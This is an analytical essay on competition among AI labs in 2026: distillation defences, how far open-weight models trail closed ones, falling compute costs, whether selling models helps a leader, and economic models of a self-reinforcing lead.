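The American agencies recommend hindering distillation by looking for unusual patterns of use, sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also harm customers whom the company mistakes for distillers. A follower can evade some of these defenses by spreading its requests over many accounts, so the defenses will probably make distillation more expensive rather than end it.

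A leader can stop distillation entirely by keeping its best model in-house, because rivals then have no outputs to train on. They also have no product to study. But the leader gives up the income from selling the model, and rivals can still hire its staff, steal its files or make the same discovery themselves.

### Searching without seeing the best solution

If these defenses work, a follower has to look for improvements without knowing the best current method. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, by Yin and Wang, explains why this makes the search much harder.

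In one model of innovation, a solution consists of many components, each with its own score. There are two ways to try to set a new record. An incremental innovator starts with the best existing solution and replaces one component until it finds a better version of that component. A radical innovator replaces every component at once, which is riskier but does not require access to the existing solution.

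A leader can make incremental changes to the best solution. A follower without access to that solution can refine its own, worse one, but many such refinements will not be enough to set a record. Otherwise, it has to try a much larger change and hope the result beats a solution it cannot see.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. In the model, the chance of a new record after n attempts falls roughly as 1/ln n for those with access to the best solution, and as 1/n for everyone else. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the first group's chance falls to a half of its earlier value and the second group's to a hundredth.

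This would explain why, in Yin and Wang's data, record holders keep setting records while everyone else's chances of setting one fall steeply. The data come from data-science competitions where participants could not see one another's work. Part of the pattern may be due to ability, since record holders are probably better at the task.

Their finding that openness more than doubled the number of new records depends less on differences in ability. It comes from a series of programming competitions whose organizers at first showed everyone's solutions immediately, but later hid them for the first two days. The difference appears both between the two kinds of competition and within the later ones, where contestants set records faster once the solutions became public.

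AI labs can learn more about each other's work than participants in a closed competition can, because they can test a leader's product, read its announcements and hire its staff. DeepSeek knew which general approach had worked for OpenAI's o1, though not OpenAI's exact solution, so it had much less to work out for itself. To get the full benefit of secrecy, a leader would have to hide the direction of its research as well as the details.

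The model also implies that a follower's progress will be uneven. The follower may go a long time without an important success and then catch up through one large discovery. That discovery could even put it ahead, which copying the leader could never do. It can then build on its better solution with incremental improvements that the former leader cannot see.

### Would AI researchers keep secrets better?

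Labs are starting to give AI systems more of their research work, which could stop techniques from reaching rivals through people. An AI system cannot accept a job at another company, and the lab can record everything it writes, restrict what it knows and erase its memory after each project. Human staff would resent such close supervision, and many would leave.

The number of people who know a secret could also fall sharply. If a lab employs 1,000 researchers and 10 percent leave each year, 100 people a year take knowledge elsewhere. If 50 people direct AI systems instead and leave at the same rate, only five a year do. On this view, secrets would last longer because hiring and gossip would spread them more slowly.

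There are also good reasons to expect the opposite. The remaining 50 people would each know far more about the whole project, so a single departure could reveal more than dozens do today. Labs are also protected now largely because their knowledge is scattered among people's memories. AIs doing the research would keep much of that knowledge in files, instructions and experiment logs, or in their own parameters. A thief who copied all of these would get the lab's methods, its record of failures and the AIs that do its research.

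Even with automated research, rivals could study and distill a released model as easily as before, and they could assign their own AI researchers to the work. Automation could make a leader's secrets last much longer if most techniques now spread through staff, but it would make little difference if most spread through products and publications, as o1's general approach did, unless the leader also stopped releasing its best models.

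## How far behind are the followers now?

Anyone can compare the models that labs release, though nobody can observe secrets leaking between labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other closed labs keep the parameters of their best models private and compete for first place. Developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are trying to catch up with that group as a whole. In 2026, no closed lab held first place for as long as six months, and the best open-weight models were usually three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

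### Turnover among the closed labs

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). The Decoder reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken first place, and soon afterwards that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed it by 57 points to 53. In June, Anthropic regained the lead by four points with Claude Fable 5, although customers could not use the model at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

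The lead kept changing in the autumn. On September 4, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later the two were tied at 53 points (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, when only selected users had access to it. Anthropic regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Not counting the tie, first place passed from one company to another at least five times between January and November.

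A lead of a few points is weak evidence about which lab is ahead, because a change of tests can erase it. Willison recorded a first score of 61 for GPT-6 Astra, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then replaced some of its tests, and on the new version GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol by six points. On a later version, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.

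Google's position changed most. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that some industry insiders doubted Google could still catch up, since its best model ranked tenth on September 3. Eight weeks later Google ranked first. Labs usually need months to train and test a frontier model, so Google must have been closer to the lead in September than its released models suggested. It had promised its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June and still had not released it, and rankings of released models depend on release schedules as well as ability.

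In April 2023, AIwire (2023) quoted an Anthropic pitch deck for investors, obtained by TechCrunch, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". GPT-4 had come out a few weeks earlier. It went on to lead another index for a record length of time, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, so a lasting lead probably looked more plausible then than it does now.

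The prediction is about models that come after 2026, so nobody can test it yet. But if one company were about to move permanently out of reach, it should already have a large lead, and no company does. The rankings fit a weaker version better, in which a small group of companies stays ahead of everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top three places in January and again in November, although Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai all ranked above Google in early September.

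### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses the same scale over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

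Other groups have made similar comparisons with different tests:

- Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, or ECI, which merges many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results for hacking and for visual reasoning.
- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, with results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time.
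- CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares Chinese models with American ones.

| Source | What the test covers | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking exercises | Mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
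| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Mid-2026 | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, judged from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |

The lags in this section are measured in calendar time and are not catch-up times or capability gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, as of June 17, 2026, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model 3.4 months older, while Claude Fable 5 scored nine points above both.

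A leader's newest release does not affect the lag, so the lag can hold steady while the gap in scores grows. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, when it was 64 days behind. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368, leaving Kimi 31 points below the frontier. The lag rose to 69 days, as it would have without the new model.

### Why the measurements disagree

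Part of the difference comes from when each group measures the lag. An open model falls one more day behind every day until a better open model replaces it, which is how Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93. Raschka measures on release day, when a model's lag is smallest, and gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in its period. If an open model starts 64 days behind and its successor arrives 90 days later, also 64 days behind, the average lag is 109 days.

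The measured lag depends just as much on what counts as a match. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. It counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is generous to the follower, and the average lag rises from four months to six when Epoch AI instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher.

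The size of the capability gap supports the longer figure. Open models averaged 8 points below the closed frontier, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise 8 points. OpenAI took about eight and a half months to make a gain of roughly the same size, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Open models are also much closer on some tasks than on others. In AISI's 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and cannot tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill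 or failed to keep track of a long task.

A developer can truthfully report that its model matches a leading one or trails it by a wide margin, depending on the test. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

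CAISI's figure of eight months is the longest lag in the table partly because it describes one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rather than the best open model available. AISI also tested V4 Pro and found it five months behind on the short exercises. But on the long attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release.

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking also depends on the test. AISI's range of four to seven months is down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

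### The day the gap was supposed to close

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind, though on a different index.

Dborin did not take the line very seriously. Artificial Analysis publishes results for 18 benchmarks and sub-indices, and the average lag across all of them stayed just under five months throughout. Open models went from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. A forum post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew the curve using Epoch AI's index and found no collapse at the end.

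Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, so a straight line probably describes it poorly. A closed lab makes a research advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap until the next advance. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and tests each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

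If this is right, extrapolating from the later part of any era will predict parity, but the trend will break when the next era begins. The halving pattern is also based on only two steps. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to count on that.

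### The falling cost of old abilities

Followers can stay within months of leaders that have far more chips because matching an old ability takes less compute each year. Forecasters call this yearly decline catch-up algorithmic progress. It is usually faster than progress at the frontier because followers can use distillation and know that the target is reachable.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025, after training that used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about one-eleventh as much training computation. Epoch AI labels its computation estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

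The "cost" in these estimates can be the price of running a model or the computation used to train it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the running cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Much of the saving comes from smaller models. In August 2026 Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored only one point less than GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from two months earlier.

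*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall more slowly, by fivefold to tenfold a year, but also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. The statistical method alone can change the estimate enormously. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fits a line to the results of one coding test in three ways and gets halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, equivalent to annual falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and more than 3,000-fold.

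Estimates for training are just as contested. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, posted on the forum LessWrong, tracked the least training computation that any of them had used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis's index. That amount fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the analyst averaged the results. Earlier work, which covered only pretraining, had found a threefold yearly drop.

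A critic replied that the method's results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, which suggests that it is unreliable. The critic also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had made later models look efficient, but withdrew this objection after the analyst removed both and the higher figure fell only to 44-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training computation partly because they use more for each answer. The analyst and the critic still ended with similar estimates. The analyst guessed 20-fold a year overall, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold, and the critic's forecast for one particular score implied about 13-fold.

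If training efficiency improves 16-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training computation would match the leader's model ten months later. At 60-fold a year, it would take a little under seven months. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in less time than that, with slightly less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training computation. Either that estimate is too high, or a follower that learns directly from the leader's models can improve faster than the average rate.

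### What the lags leave out

Several things distort the measured lags, and the most important ones make followers look closer than they are.

**Unreleased models.** Labs have their best models for some time before they sell them, so the measured lag is too short. Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Anthropic still limited its Mythos model to selected users, about two months after the model's existence became known. Epoch AI's average for January to May leaves out models without enough public scores.

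Followers delay their releases too, which makes the lag too long. Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test its safety, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The lag between the projects themselves is

measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 for 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 14 days before publishing its parameters. The real lag would then be 110 days, rather than the measured 64. Labs seldom disclose these delays, so outsiders can't correct for them accurately. The leader's delay is probably longer in most cases, because an open-weight developer gains little by waiting while a leader can use a private model for its own research.

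Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Public tests therefore make the lag look shorter than it is. Artificial Analysis has responded by doubling the weight of private test material in its Intelligence Index to 40 percent, but developers can still target the other 60 percent.

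The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. A hacking test of the released model therefore makes Moonshot look further behind than it is. Closed labs also restrict their public models, which can make the gap look smaller than it is. Mozilla points out that Claude Fable 5's index score is for the deployed system with its fallbacks, so the underlying model may be better than the score suggests.

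**Performance on real work.** Closed labs whose models nearly tie on benchmarks may be further apart on work that matters to customers. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average score was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index.

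Open models also lag further on some tests than on others. Kimi K3 was within a point of the leading closed model on a test of computer-terminal tasks, but Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of it on professional tasks, enough to win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved 41 percent of the facts hidden in a very long text, compared with 89 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shortfall has been shrinking, however. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out, yet Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

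## Does selling its models help a leader or its pursuers?

Selling its models mainly gives a leader revenue, which pays for chips, staff and experiments. Customers' use of the models also produces data that can improve them. But rivals can study a model that is on sale, distill it and use it in their own research. A lab that keeps its model in-house protects its techniques, but it needs funding from someone other than customers to buy chips.

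Gan's equation for a follower that both copies and invents gives a rough way to weigh these effects. The gap settles at the difference between the two projects' own research speeds, divided by the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The table applies the equation to hypothetical numbers, assuming that income from sales gives a project four times as many chips, which doubles its research speed under Gan's square-root rule.

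| Case | Leader's speed (units a month) | Follower's own speed | Share of gap closed monthly | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader sells nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 units | 5 months |
| The leader sells, and diffusion stays the same | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 15 units | 7.5 months |
| The leader sells, and diffusion doubles | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 7.5 units | 3.75 months |
| The leader sells nothing, and its customers go to the follower | 1 | 1 | 10% | None | None |

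If selling doubles the rate of diffusion, the leader ends up with a larger capability gap but a shorter calendar lag. The rate would have to triple to bring the gap back down to 5 units, but a 50% increase is enough to bring the lag back to five months. Nobody has measured how much selling a model speeds up diffusion. If the leader withholds its model, customers will probably buy from someone else, and their money could let the follower catch up.

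### Can a project afford not to trade?

In a 2019 reply to Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas, Christiano argued that companies let others use their technology because they get paid for it, and that they spend the money on developing more. A project that refuses to sell its technology will end up with fewer chips and less technology than competitors that sell theirs. It can't just rely on other companies' technology either, because they charge for it and the project needs something to sell in order to pay them.

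Christiano thought this held until a project was a large fraction of the world economy. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, and would then be more like a "coalition of states" than a company. If a small project's secrets made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world in the normal way, by selling products.

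Kokotajlo agreed that hoarding models loses in the long run, but replied that a project might need to do it for only a few years. At the time, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. A company with astounding AI should easily find wealthy backers. Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone could take over the world through sales, since a company that successful would "get nationalized or taxed or copied".

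Rapid growth makes it much harder for a leading project to hold its models back from sale. As Kokotajlo came to understand the objection, investors who can afford the leading project one year may be far poorer than those who can afford it three years later. Suppose a project has a fixed budget equal to 30 percent of the world's spending on AI, and that spending triples every year. After three years, the same budget is about 1 percent of the total. Kokotajlo conceded that a hoarding project's lead would shrink along with its share of funding. He suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to fund such a project, so that its budget grew as fast as everyone else's.

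### What the labs' finances show

Some of these claims can be checked against the finances Anthropic disclosed before its stock-market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Investors are clearly willing to provide the kind of sums Kokotajlo had in mind.

But costs have grown too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, mostly for computing. The first year's payments are about 70 times DeepMind's annual loss in 2019. If Anthropic had stopped selling at the end of September, and the payments after the first year were spread evenly, $131 billion would have covered them for about a year and a half, with nothing left for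 salaries. Kokotajlo had counted on backers to cover costs for a few years. A lab without customers would need fewer chips, but according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), Anthropic largely cannot cancel its computing contracts.

Investors also had sales to consider. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later. By October 31, 2026, it had reached $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The headline losses are misleading, since $34 billion of the $42 billion Anthropic lost in 2025 was an accounting charge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that revenue now exceeds the cost of computing, and Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

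Christiano was closer to the truth about private funding. The company's long-term commitments are about eleven times its annualized revenue, so its suppliers are counting on future sales. A lab that announced it would sell nothing could hardly have signed the same contracts. Google comes closest to having the patient parent company that Kokotajlo described, because advertising and other businesses can support its AI research, but it also sells access to its models.

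Kokotajlo's argument about governments has held up better. The American federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so Anthropic's $70.7 billion bill would be about 1.4 percent of that. A large state could therefore pay for a frontier project that sold nothing, and keep paying as costs rose. But the leading labs in 2026 are still companies with customers, so no one has tried this at the frontier yet.

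High revenue is not a secure advantage. Anthropic's sales grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. If that is right, a leader's income depends on its current models and grows more slowly within months when a competitor catches up.

### Selling the service and keeping the method

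A commenter on the 2019 exchange suggested that an AI company could sell its services without giving away its secrets, just as Google had sold the benefits of its search algorithms for years without revealing the algorithms. The commenter added that the company could forbid customers to use its services for AI research. Kokotajlo liked the idea and said that companies would obviously do this whenever they could.

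The leading closed labs now work roughly this way. They sell their models' answers, keep the parameters and training methods private, and limit how customers can use the answers to build competing models. This removes much of the conflict between Christiano and Kokotajlo. Christiano's objection applies to a lab that withholds its products, but a lab can keep its discoveries secret and still earn $81 billion a year by selling answers.

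The separation is incomplete because the answers most useful to an honest customer are also the best material for distillation. The leader can reduce the risk by using each new model privately for a while and selling the previous one until then. At Anthropic's October pace, a month without any sales would cost about $6.8 billion. Holding back only the newest model costs far less, as long as the older one is good enough to keep customers from leaving, so a close rival limits how long the leader can wait.

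### The RAND model of a self-reinforcing lead

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* asks whether income and use could make a lead grow indefinitely. The competitors in this model are two blocs, such as countries or alliances. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), in deployment, meaning how widely the economy uses AI (z), and in hardware (h). The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

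change in x = λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ρx + λ₂z − τ × (any excess of z over h)

change in h = μy + λ₃h

The three λ terms represent each gap's tendency to shrink (if negative) or grow (if positive) by itself. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). A hardware shortage holds back deployment (τ). Extra income (the gap y) pays for more hardware (μ).

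Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z, the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If investment responds slowly, the capital gap becomes a fourth variable, and at first only 70 percent of the technology and deployment gaps is reflected in the income gap. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays divergence but cannot prevent it.

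The blocs converge if the forces that shrink the gaps outweigh the feedback between the gaps. With plentiful hardware, this requires λ₁ + λ₂ to be negative and λ₁λ₂ to exceed βρ. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead dies out. If β and ρ are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing, even though rivals continue to copy the technology.

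Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of parameters, gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months, and simulated each pair of blocs for 20 years. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In the rest, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

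| Cause of the growing lead | How it works | Condition | Runs with a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Better AI speeds up the development of AI | λ₁ > 0 | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | Income buys hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI | λ₁ < 0 and βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) | 80 |
| Development flywheel | Use improves the AI, which leads to wider use | λ₁ < 0 and βρ > λ₁λ₂ | 2 |

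The condition for the hardware moat assumes fast investment. In a later summary, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

### What drives the result

The most important assumption is the range for λ₁. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five of every eight runs the technology gap reinforced itself from the start. About 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the others. The overall figure of 39 to 62 percent therefore mostly reflects how often Sytsma assumed self-reinforcing technology and is not an estimate of how likely dominance is.

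The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from software whose efficiency doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that a leader with automated research speeds this up fourfold. That adds 3 × 1.4, or 4.2. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader after rivals have copied what they can:

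4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53.

How much remains with the leader is exactly what people disagree about. If only a twentieth did, the limit would be about 0.1.

Pure flywheels make up a tiny share of the results because deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, after which the leader has to rely on its income to buy more hardware. The flywheel condition itself holds in about 86 percent of cases where λ₁ is negative, with β and ρ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Sytsma chose those ranges because there was no evidence to narrow them down.

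For a lab deciding whether to sell, the model's biggest omission is any benefit to followers from wider deployment. In the equations, deployment improves the leader's technology but doesn't affect how fast that technology spreads. If rivals learned as much from the leader's products as the leader did, β would effectively be zero. The flywheel and the hardware moat would then both stop working, and only self-reinforcing technology could keep the lead growing.

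Sytsma also assumes that diffusion stays equally strong as the gap widens, and acknowledges that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, the lead would become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The model is most useful for showing that income and use could sustain a lead without an intelligence explosion, but it gives little reason to think that they will.

### Why the answer differs for a country

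Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world describes a scenario of accelerating growth in which the largest economy pulls away, but countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc. A country without trading partners therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States has about a quarter.

That share could rise. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If AI did the same for the ratio between American output and everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total. For China, the same calculation gives two-thirds. A country in that position could threaten to stop trading. Because no country makes every part of a computer chip alone, stopping trade might temporarily cut every country's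 output to a third of its previous level. Even then, the leading country would keep its majority and could later outgrow the others. The threat might let it negotiate a deal that kept its advantage without stopping trade.

The essay's main doubt about whether a leading country could outgrow the world is that its technology would spread. AI is most valuable in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to a German manufacturer, for example, which would end up with advanced robots on German soil. Each sale benefits the seller, but the rest of the world also learns something from it, and the seller has no reason to count that against the sale. Only a government could block all such sales, and doing so would make its own citizens poorer in the short run. The essay concludes that a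 leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort.

A company doesn't have this coordination problem, since it can refuse any sale that would spread its technology. But a country can keep its AI at home and still have a huge market, while a company has to sell to outsiders to earn anything. To outgrow the world, the company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's productive capital, which the essay puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of self-replicating factories and robots, it would have to double them every month for nine months. The essay originally estimated that each doubling would take about a year. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, and a rival would probably have broken the monopoly by then. According to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible if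 AI software improves dramatically first.

A company also needs its government's permission to trade. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's warnings to investors that American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, and that China could respond by restricting access to American models. A government might accept this loss of revenue to preserve a national lead, even if the loss weakened the company that produced the lead.

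### What followers can do about it

Followers can pool their research. Suppose a leader makes ten private discoveries a year and five followers make four each. The followers' pool then has 20 discoveries, which matches the leader's total even if half are duplicates. But each follower would like to read the others' secrets and withhold its own best ones. Kokotajlo pointed out that a large coalition leaks, so the leader may learn from the followers more easily than they learn from the leader. Similarly, the second- to tenth-strongest countries could always unite against the strongest one, but they rarely do. Kokotajlo expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, which would still stop one project from dominating.

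A follower can also give its model away to reduce the leader's income. Suppose a new model earns the leader $1 billion a month until an open-weight model matches it, and $0.2 billion a month after that. The leader's model earns $12 billion in its first year if open models are a year behind, but only $5.6 billion if they are four months behind. The follower also gives up income, so this suits companies that make their money elsewhere.

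There is little sign so far that open models are depriving the leaders of the revenue they need. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, even though the best open models were usually only three to seven months behind. Many customers will evidently pay for models that are a few months ahead. Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster without open models, but they haven't stopped it from financing its next models.

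Governments have stronger tools than companies do. Sytsma modelled a follower's bloc intervening once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. The second figure is low partly because Sytsma defined the package to lower λ₁ by only 0.06, which is rarely enough to make a self-reinforcing gap start to shrink when λ₁ can be as high as 0.50. Acting earlier raised that success rate to about 25 percent.

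Followers may also try harder than the leader. In 1983 the economist Jennifer Reinganum used a model to show that a challenger can have more reason than the incumbent to pursue a major innovation. For example, if a leader earns $100 million a year and a follower earns $10 million, both might pursue a new product that would earn its inventor $120 million a year. The leader would gain only $20 million a year by replacing its own product, while the follower would gain $110 million. Similarly, Josh Lerner found in 1997 that among disk drive makers, who competed to store more data in the same space, companies behind the leader tended to innovate more.

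This reasoning is weaker when the leader expects to lose its market. If the follower's success would cut the leader's income to $10 million, the leader also has $110 million at stake. AI labs seem to be in this position. Their models become outdated within months, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by using AI to improve AI. A company with that outlook is unlikely to rely on its existing sales.

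Motivation also matters less when research is so expensive. Economic models suggest that competitors who are far behind tend to give up, and an AI lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can't make up the difference by being more motivated. The disk-drive evidence is therefore a reason to expect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep overtaking one another, but it is much less informative about small labs. It may also understate what a close follower can do, since an AI lab can buy access to the leader's best model and use it to help design a better one, which no disk-drive maker could do with a rival's drive.

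## What do diminishing returns to intelligence do to a lead?

A lead is worth defending only if the leader's model can do useful things that a slightly weaker one can't. Many people expect such differences to matter less as AI improves, and they often give "diminishing returns to intelligence" as the reason. The phrase covers three separate claims:

- More input buys less capability. Each further tenfold increase in computation removes fewer of a model's remaining errors.
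- More capability buys less useful work. A brilliant model can't finish a five-year clinical trial in a week.
- More research buys fewer discoveries. New ideas take more and more effort to find, which matters most once AI does the research.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. None of them automatically lets a follower catch up.

### One lead, measured three ways

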